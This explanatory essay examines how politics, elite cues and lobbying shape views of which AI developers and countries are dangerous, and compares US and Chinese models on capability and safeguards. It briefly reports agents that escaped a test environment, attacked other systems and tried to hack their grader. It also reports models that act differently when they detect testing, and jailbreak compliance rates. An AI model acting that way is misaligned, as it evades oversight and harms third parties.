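# How politics and government relations shape views of which AI developers and countries are dangerous

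## Who is called dangerous, and how politics could change the answer

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), threat attribution is a person's or government's judgement about who poses the danger. It mostly concerns advanced AI, meaning general-purpose models that can write software, do research and operate computers with little supervision. Many people who build or study such models expect them to cause serious harm through cyberattacks, biological weapons, systems that escape their developers' control, or economic upheaval, but they disagree about whom to blame. A powerful new model may look dangerous because the company behind it is careless, because a hostile state may build its equal first, or because companies and states are all rushing because they fear one another.

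People's views about who is dangerous are separate from their views about how large the risk is. Two people may both put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten, yet one wants to restrain American companies and the other wants those companies to beat China. Someone else may think a catastrophe very unlikely and still regard China as its most likely cause. A survey that measures only how worried people are would count the first two as agreeing, although they want opposite policies.

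In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down how fast they improve their models. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) traced the danger partly to commercial competition among these companies, including his own. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that President Donald Trump refused, wanting to keep the American lead over China, and dismissed the companies' fears as "a hoax". According to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026), Trump also called the appeal a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment.

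Much of the evidence on who is called dangerous concerns a few actors. The Trump administration, in office since January 2025, prefers light regulation and has made American dominance the aim of its AI policy. Anthropic makes the Claude models and argues for regulation of its own industry. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and competes with Anthropic, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported Amodei's call. Both companies are frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models of their time. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot release many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Chinese party-state (the Communist Party and the government it directs) regulates those developers and sets national AI policy.

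### Four attributions

People who blame domestic companies usually point to commercial incentives. A company that spends months on testing may lose customers to one that does not, and Amodei calls the result a "race to the bottom". He also cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He writes that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

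AI companies have always drawn suspicion from more than one political camp, but the complaints have changed. In June 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* described a dispute over what "AI safety" meant. Some critics feared that models would discriminate by skin colour or gender. Critics on the right saw the companies' guardrails against offensive output as proof of "woke" bias, and Elon Musk worked to redefine safety as removing those guardrails. By 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had a different complaint about a domestic company. He said Amodei's proposal smacked of regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes rules for its own benefit.

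People who see a foreign state as the main danger argue that whoever leads in AI will gain military and economic power over everyone else. In remarks quoted by Garekar, Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins". This is the race narrative, which holds that the United States and China are competing for decisive AI dominance and that the loser faces grave harm. One can accept part of it without accepting Trump's conclusion. In a January 2026 essay summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei argued that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity and that nobody should give its AI industry "a giant boost" during that period.

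People may also see their own government as dangerous. A state that controls powerful AI could watch its citizens more closely, or build weapons that work without soldiers' consent. The same January essay warned of abuse within democracies, and SiliconANGLE reports that Amodei supported laws to protect civil liberties and great caution over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Trump took nearly the opposite position, writing that the only safeguard the nation needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". How much that reassures people will depend largely on how much they trust the president.

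The last view is that the competition itself is the danger. Two developers might each prefer to spend a year on safety if the other did the same. But if neither can check what the other is doing, each has a reason to keep building, and both end up with less safety than they wanted. This can happen even if neither is reckless or malicious. Amodei's plan is based on this view. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, companies in democracies would then agree on common limits with government support, and democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Sacks rejected the premise, writing that a company that finds its own models frightening can slow down by itself and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The central disagreement is over whether one developer's restraint reduces the danger or only gives the lead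 to a less careful rival.

Amodei holds some version of all four views, and presumably many members of the public do too. People often differ in how much weight they give each view. A forced-choice question hides this because it makes people choose between two goals when they may hold both.

### How politics could move the judgement

Few people can inspect a frontier model or a developer's safety practices, so most must rely on what others tell them. An elite cue is a signal from a trusted political leader that people use to form or change an opinion. The standard account of how cues work is the Receive-Accept-Sample model, from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. The teaching summary *John Zaller's RAS Model* lists the model's axioms. People who pay more attention to an issue receive more messages about it. People resist messages that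 clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. When asked for an opinion, they answer from whatever considerations come most readily to mind.

If attribution works this way, a president who repeatedly names China as the danger will shift the views of his own supporters most, especially those who follow politics closely, because they hear him and see him as their leader. Opponents who follow politics closely will shift least, or will shift the other way once their own leaders respond. People who ignore politics will hardly change their views. The gap between the parties should therefore be wider among people who pay more attention to politics.

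A party's backing can affect support for a policy more than the policy's content does. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students with firm political views what looked like a newspaper report on a welfare programme. Some read about a generous programme that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, and others about a harsh one that paid $250. Cohen also varied which party supported it. On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals' support averaged 5.46 when Democrats backed the programme and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives' support averaged 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 without it. The content of the programme had no direct effect on either group. When asked what had shaped their views, the students rated the influence of the proposal's details at 5.71 out of 7 and that of the typical Democrat's or Republican's beliefs at 3.25.

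In a later experiment, Cohen found that the party's position changed what people believed the facts of the policy were, so a cue could change what someone believes about a developer as well as how much they like it. He also expected cues to work best on ambiguous matters that bear on the group's values, and the relative danger of two AI companies is surely ambiguous to most voters. But he had fewer than eighty students in the first experiment and chose them for their strong partisanship, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to the general public.

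Cohen unexpectedly found that each party persuaded people more when it took a position against its usual leanings, perhaps because people trust speakers who seem to argue against their own interest. This bears on the September dispute, since a chief executive who asks for limits on his own industry would gain from the same effect. He would lose that advantage if people believed the charge of regulatory capture, because the limits would then look like a benefit to his company.

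Messages can sometimes change opinions without a party label. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders 2016) reports nine survey experiments on international issues, including climate change and the rise of China, that gave people the same expert view under different labels. Where the parties' supporters did not yet differ much and many people did not share the experts' view, even experts from the opposing party shifted opinion. Where supporters had already divided, only messages from their own side worked. Who can change people's views of AI danger therefore depends on timing. A neutral scientist may persuade supporters of both parties about a developer this year, but fail to persuade either group after a year of partisan argument about it.

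A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by which aspect of an issue a message stresses, and it can occur without a trusted leader. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, so as to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example was American news during the Cold War, which presented foreign civil wars as problems, communist rebels as their source, and American support for the other side as the solution. Choosing a cause is, in effect, choosing whom to present as a threat. A reporter could accurately describe the same AI incident as one company's negligence or as a by-product of the contest with China, and each description would lead readers to blame a different culprit.

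Entman illustrated the power of wording with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22 percent did when it was described as letting 400 die. Omissions matter as much as wording. Entman observed that in the debate before the 1991 Gulf War, the news offered war now or sanctions first and left out negotiation. A story about AI that offers only faster development or tighter chip controls similarly leaves out an agreement with China. Entman also warned that a frame in a text may not affect readers, who bring their own settled ideas to it.

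Securitisation, a term from the international relations scholars Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, goes further than framing by presenting an issue as a threat to national survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. A leader makes the claim, an audience accepts it, and the government then takes measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed. Applied to AI, the theory implies that talk of a contest for survival will lead people to place the danger abroad, since a nation fighting for survival usually has a foreign enemy. It also implies that a domestic company that resists the government's plans may come to look like a security problem. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real, because leaders can securitise real dangers as well as invented ones.

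Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people often doubt a problem because they dislike the solutions that usually come with it. In their climate experiment, as reported in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), participants read a forecast that temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, followed by a proposed policy. When the policy stressed a carbon tax or other regulation, 22 percent of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55 percent when it stressed the free market. Democrats' belief did not depend on the policy. The tendency is not limited to conservatives, since in another experiment, on crime, people who favoured gun control played down the frequency of violent burglaries when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. The experiments were small, with 120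 to 188 participants each.

If the finding extends to AI, opponents of regulation should doubt warnings about domestic companies when the proposed remedy is regulation, and believe in the danger more readily when the remedy is to beat China. People who dislike military competition should doubt the Chinese threat for the same reason. This stretches the original finding, which concerned whether people believed in a problem at all. Someone who dislikes a remedy could deny the danger, or could accept it but blame a culprit whose remedy they prefer. Only the second response changes whom they blame. Trump's comments in September fit the first. He called the companies' fears a hoax and said that strong regulation would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His comments don't show whether he disliked regulation before he disbelieved the danger.

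Hostility toward a rival group can affect whom people see as dangerous, even without any message about AI. Henri Tajfel and John Turner's social identity theory, from the 1970s, holds that people draw part of their sense of self from their groups and favour those groups over others, especially when the groups compete. Political scientists have since found that partisans discriminate against opponents even in matters unrelated to politics. People would then blame a developer more for the same conduct if they associated it with the other party. If the rival group is a foreign country, both parties in the United States will blame China, and people in China will blame the United States. Opinion would then differ widely between the two countries but perhaps not between the two parties.

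### The case that people respond to facts

All five mechanisms describe how views about who is dangerous could depart from the evidence. People and governments may instead blame different developers because the developers really are different. Companies vary in how they test their models, what they publish, how well they guard against theft, and which legal system they answer to. An American company can sometimes refuse its government in ways a Chinese company cannot, and someone who worries about state misuse has good reason to care about that.

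Some research on public opinion supports this more generous view. In two experiments reported in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, Bullock (2011) found that people who had information about a policy responded to it at least as much as to cues from party leaders. He added that people rarely have even a modest amount of this information, so the result is only partly reassuring. On AI, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used survey answers to map which attitudes go together, and concluded that people do not simply follow partisan cues. Respondents' judgement of whether existing European Union regulation was adequate was among the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements. However, the map cannot show where that judgement came from, and respondents could have taken it from a party leader.

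Zaller later partly retreated from his early position. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), he wrote that his book had given too little weight to opinions that leaders cannot easily shape, such as views on abortion. In one American panel study, people's answers on abortion in 1982 and 1997 correlated at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation for party identification. Zaller also argued that politicians often follow what they expect voters to want. President John F. Kennedy, for example, doubted that the United States could succeed in Vietnam but believed that voters would not re-elect him if he let Vietnam fall to communism. By the same logic, a president may talk about China because voters already fear it.

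Opinions about AI developers are probably easier to change than opinions about abortion. Most people have known for decades what they think about abortion, but few had heard of Anthropic before 2023. Fear of China is older and may be harder to change. If so, leaders can more easily change which American company people distrust than whether they distrust China.

### Why a party gap settles so little

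Suppose a survey finds that 60 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats name Chinese developers as the chief danger. Zaller warns against attributing such a gap to party leaders on the basis of one survey, because several causes could produce the same pattern. Republicans may be taking cues from their leaders, Republicans and Democrats may weigh the same facts by different values, or people who already feared China may have joined the Republican party. Research on abortion that Zaller discusses found that some well-informed partisans who cared about the issue changed their views to fit their party, while others switched parties instead.

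A simple model makes the difficulty plain. For each party, let

A = a + bF + cC

where A is the share of its members who blame Chinese developers, F is the real difference in risk between Chinese and American developers as far as people can know it, and C is the strength of the political message that China is the danger. The term a stands for what members would think anyway, while b and c measure how far they respond to the facts and to the message. Writing R for Republicans and D for Democrats, the gap between the parties is

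A(R) − A(D) = [a(R) − a(D)] + [b(R) − b(D)]F + [c(R) − c(D)]C.

A single survey measures only the left-hand side and, however precise, can't separate the three terms on the right. Finding no gap also proves little, because if a message moves both parties equally, the last term is zero even though politics has changed views in both parties.

Political influence and a response to facts can be told apart when either the politics or the facts change and the other does not. If a developer falls out with the government but its conduct and test results stay the same, the president's supporters will come to see it as more dangerous if politics shapes their views, but not if they are responding to facts. If a serious accident happens and party leaders say nothing about it, people who respond to facts will shift towards blaming the company responsible, whichever party they support.

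The American budget deficit is a real case of this kind. Zaller shows that in 2007, under George W. Bush, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem. By 2011, under Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to do so. In both years the difference was largest among the best informed. The deficit had grown enormously in between, which might explain a general rise in concern but not why Republicans became the more concerned party. Zaller concedes, however, that these data contain no direct evidence of what any leader said or who heard it.

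Better evidence comes from people in the same party who hear different messages. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed American liberals became more favourable to the Vietnam War because the loud pro-war message had reached them and the antiwar message had not yet. Highly informed liberals heard both and turned against the war. Both groups saw the same war and had similar values, so the facts alone cannot easily explain the split. If attentive and inattentive members of one party similarly moved in opposite directions in their opinions of an AI developer, that would be strong evidence of political influence.

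An experiment can do this more cleanly. Researchers could show a random half of participants a good safety record for a developer and the rest a bad one, and independently vary whether a Republican or a Democratic leader calls the developer dangerous. If the record changes opinions in both parties and the leader's party hardly matters, people are judging by the facts. Cohen's welfare study used this design and found that party mattered more than the content of the policy. Swapping an American company's name for a Chinese one would be a weaker test, because the name carries information about laws, oversight and likely customers, and a careful person with no hostility to China might reasonably respond to that information.

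Since nobody can run such an experiment on a government, one has to compare how it treats developers whose conduct is similar, and check whether a security finding came before or after a political quarrel. Garekar reports that in June 2026 the White House barred two advanced Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity guardrails. That reason would be more convincing if officials applied the same standard to comparable models from companies they liked. Unequal treatment still wouldn't prove a political motive, since a government may have secret evidence about one developer that it lacks about another.

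## How American and Chinese AI developers compare on measurable risks

Showing that politics has distorted someone's view of an AI developer requires some idea of what an undistorted view would be. Researchers have measured a few differences between American and Chinese developers fairly well, mainly how capable their models are and how readily those models help with a cyberattack. They know much less about how carefully the companies work in private, and no test can measure what a government intends to do with AI.

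### The capability gap

Most estimates from mid-2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones, measured as the time since an American model first matched the leading Chinese model's current performance.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, American companies built every leading model between 2023 and the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag varying over time from four to fourteen months. These estimates have wide margins of error. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025 with a score of 144.6, which American models had reached around April, so it was about eight months behind. But the plausible range for its score was 141.0 to 147.2. American models passed the bottom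 of that range in December 2024 and the top in the summer of 2025, so the lag could have been anywhere from five months to a year.

In May 2026 the US government's own tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested the model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It scores models using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is from every model's successes and failures. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. According to a commenter who quoted CAISI's scores in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*,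 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800, each give or take 28. That 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds of success about 14 times as high (10 to the power 460/400), so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

The next Chinese model, GLM-5.2, came closer to American models. The Beijing company Z.ai released it in June with open weights. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, the lag was four months. The results below, in percent, compare GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

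| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
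| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 performs about as well as the other three models in mathematics and science, where all four score above 90 percent. It falls far behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private so that developers cannot train on the answers. Z.ai placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it clearly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Public test scores may overstate the ability of models tuned to those tests.

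The gap looks much smaller when it is estimated in percent. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated it at 6 percent for June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3 percent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). These percentages can't be converted into months, and they depend heavily on the choice of tests. For example, GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 4 points on the science questions and by 36 on PortBench.

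After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some observers concluded that the gap between Chinese and American models had nearly closed. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on the evaluation site Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites his report but adds that Kimi K3 still trailed both American models in the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The newsletter Interconnects estimated the remaining gap at three to five months.

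American companies have since released newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, predicted that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls (government limits on selling technology such as advanced chips abroad) and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

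A short lag can mean a large difference in ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Since January 2026, the open models had trailed by an average of four months and 8 index points. Epoch AI puts the usual pace of progress at 14 points a year, so an 8-point gain would normally take about seven months. Closed models had apparently been improving faster than usual, so a four-month lag meant a larger difference in ability than before.

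### Security and safeguards

How dangerous a model is also depends on whether criminals can get it to help them and whether outsiders can take over an agent working for someone else. CAISI has tested Chinese models for both risks since September 2025, when NIST announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), a blog's summary, reports that DeepSeek's models complied with publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) in 95 to 100 percent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the American models.

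GLM-5.2 did better. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. When it worked as an agent with emails and documents, none of the known hijacking attacks succeeded. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

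*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on joint British and American testing soon after the model's release, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, but that it was much worse at them than the leading American models. Given 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 did not use any of them to run code of its own choosing, while the American models did so with 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on that benchmark in this assessment and 21 percent in CAISI's own report two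 weeks earlier, so differences of a few points mean little.

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it made clear that American AI dominates. In November 2025 CAISI also gave models a "CCP alignment score", which measures agreement with the Chinese Communist Party rather than safety in the usual sense. A commenter in *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* pointed out that CAISI had built two of the tests on which DeepSeek V4 trailed the most, and thought a Chinese government tester might well reach the opposite result.

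The details of CAISI's work are evidence that it did not rig the result. It reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It tested GLM-5.2 with Z.ai's recommended settings, including a special prompt for mathematics. Without that prompt, the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its set-up.

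The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result with its own tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* ranked GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on 70 short cyber tasks. CAISI had also matched those two models. AISI put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and thought its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models. This is only partly independent confirmation, because Britain is an American ally and AISI works with CAISI, but Epoch AI, a private organisation, also estimates a lag of months rather than years.

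A more serious difficulty is that the Chinese models in these tests are open-weight and the American ones are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on servers they control, where extra filters can block a request, and CAISI left those filters on when it tested safeguards. People who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals, and the developer can't monitor or ban them. An American open-weight model would have the same weakness, so some of the measured difference comes from publishing the weights rather than from the developer's nationality. CAISI also ran the Chinese models on its own machines and cautioned that Z.ai's and DeepSeek's hosted services might behave differently.

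Price also affects the risk of misuse. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with little money could afford many more attempts with DeepSeek's weaker model.

### Incidents and ratings

Some of the best-documented failures at American companies involved no malicious user. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, agents got out of a test environment and attacked other systems. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published an independent investigation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, the signal developers use to train them.

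No foreign rival was involved in this, so someone who worries mainly about systems escaping control has good reason to look at American developers. Still, such incidents don't show that American companies are more careless than Chinese ones. Comparing accident rates requires knowing how many agents each company runs and for how long. A company that runs more agents, and more capable ones, will have more incidents even if it is just as careful. A company that investigates its failures and publishes the results will also look worse than one that doesn't.

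Testing before release may not catch such behaviour in either country. Rendall and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra and other work, note that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade American and Chinese developers on matters such as risk assessment and openness. In its AI Safety Index of July 2025, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI received a C, Google DeepMind a C-, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI each a D. DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) failed. These grades are more than a year old and depend heavily on what companies publish. The institute acknowledged that Chinese companies have different customs about disclosure, and that China already regulates AI in ways the United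 States does not. The grades also differ a good deal among American companies, with Meta and xAI closer to the Chinese developers than to Anthropic.

### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Chinese companies compete with American ones for customers and for places on rankings. In the strong version of the race narrative, China's leaders also want to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most mental tasks as well as a competent person, and then superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human. In this version, the winner would use superintelligence to dominate the world permanently.

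Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance at the University of Cambridge, calls the story that China is racing for a lasting lead in AI a "dangerous fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him on its assumptions, which include that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. He finds it plausible that AI will eventually reach such a point, but he disputes that China is acting as though it were in this race.

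Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* sets out much of the evidence, but it draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through whole economies without giving one country permanent dominance. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably need.

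The United States also leads in AI investment. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. According to Caixin Global, private AI investment in the United States came to $285.9 billion in the latest Stanford figures. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also question how consistently Washington is racing, since it has loosened chip controls to let Nvidia's H200 chips go to China under certain conditions.

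Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a plan for spreading AI through industry would probably leave out superintelligence whether or not the state wanted it, and a government with a secret programme would not announce it. The absence of a national computing programme is stronger evidence, because data centres on that scale would be hard to hide. Zhipu is also a poor measure of Chinese spending. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud computing and AI. Investors have also become more generous. CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its January 2026 listing to $65 billion in July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million.

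Chinese developers' stated goals provide contrary evidence. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective, and Transformer notes similar ambitions at DeepSeek and Zhipu. However, "AGI" may not mean quite the same thing in both countries. The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. A company's ambitions are also not state policy, though the party-state could adopt them if they began to look achievable.

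The Chinese government has also shown some interest in advanced AI. In 2017 it set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, and its Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer fairly reads this wording as cautious, but it still makes general AI a goal in the country's main planning document. The government also funds hardware, and in 2024 it set up the third round of a semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The fund could be part of a race for superintelligence or simply a response to losing access to foreign chips.

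Military doctrine gives clearer evidence of rivalry. China's 2019 defence white paper describes war as moving towards "intelligent warfare", and its armed forces want AI for command, reconnaissance and autonomous weapons. That gives neighbouring countries and the United States reason for concern. However, these uses don't require superintelligence, and the Pentagon is buying AI for similar purposes.

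Events in 2026 strengthened the case that Chinese companies are trying to catch up with the most advanced AI models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), more than any recent flagship model from Zhipu or DeepSeek. In September, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as still racing to build more powerful models while voicing concerns about them. Rendall and colleagues, writing after Kimi K3's release, nonetheless concluded that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They think it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. On present evidence, Chinese companies are racing to match American models, but the case that the Chinese state is racing for permanent dominance through superintelligence remains weak.

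### Being ahead, being careless and being hostile

The model in the previous section represented the real difference in risk between Chinese and American developers as a single quantity, F. That difference has at least three parts, and the country that poses more risk may not be the same for each. American developers have the most capable models, so someone who fears the most powerful system, whoever controls it, should worry about them first. American models also did best at the simulated attacks with some safeguards switched off, so a stolen or badly guarded American model could do more harm than Kimi K3.

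The tests support only the claim that Chinese open-weight models help with exploits and sensitive biology more readily than publicly available American models. Any claim that Chinese companies are less careful overall is still a guess. A fairer test would compare American and Chinese open-weight models of similar ability, then compare the companies' hosted services with all their filters running. It would also need incident reports from both countries, disclosed under the same rules.

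Hostility is the hardest to measure. A "CCP alignment score" may reveal political bias in a model's answers, which matters if millions of people get their news from it, but it can't show whether Beijing plans to use AI against anyone. A model's origin also doesn't determine who will misuse it, since a criminal in any country can download Kimi K3 and run it without Moonshot's knowledge. People have to judge a government's intentions from its past conduct, its military plans and its leaders' words, which reasonable people interpret differently. China probably doesn't have the most capable models, on the 2026 evidence, but people who call it the more dangerous country may be talking about its intentions, which benchmarks can't measure.

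## Lobbying, advertising and propaganda about a race with China

Americans mostly hear about Beijing's intentions from politicians, companies and campaign groups. Many of the companies have a financial stake in the policies they defend. Since 2018 they have cited competition with China to argue against privacy rules, safety tests and state laws, and for bigger military budgets. They have also cited it to argue both for and against selling chips to China.

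### From Facebook's hearing to the super PACs

In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer, he called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and argued that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had still hoped to bring Facebook to China. Facebook made almost all its money from advertising targeted using personal data, so strict privacy rules threatened its main business.

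Senators heard similar arguments at their hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of those hearings, describes a belief it calls "AI nationalism", which holds that American companies do necessary work when they build technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. One speaker warned against a "state-driven approach" and against copying China's regulations. Speakers could therefore present China both as the competitor that would gain from American regulation and as an example of bad regulation.

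In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, paid for a website that urged Californians to lobby their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had written in an essay against safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was China winning global dominance in place of the West. Anyone who accepts that will see a downside to every delay to an American company, but the slogan left out how long the tests would take and how large the American lead was.

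OpenAI has cited competition with China when asking for government help. In its 2025 submission on President Trump's AI Action Plan, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the company warned of "a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030". The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI argued that the rivalry justified building data centres faster, using more AI in government and relaxing copyright limits on training data. All three would help OpenAI, which needs computing power, sells to government agencies and faces lawsuits from publishers. In their own submissions, Google described a global AI competition, and Anthropic mentioned China's efforts to build powerful AI with military uses.

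Altman made a similar argument to American intelligence officials in 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. He warned them of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Meta, Facebook's parent company, funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group. In 2025 the group ran Facebook and television advertisements that warned of an AI race with China and urged Americans to "protect America's competitive edge". Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead. With fewer state laws, Meta's products would face fewer separate sets of rules. Meta has also launched two super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they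 don't coordinate with candidates.

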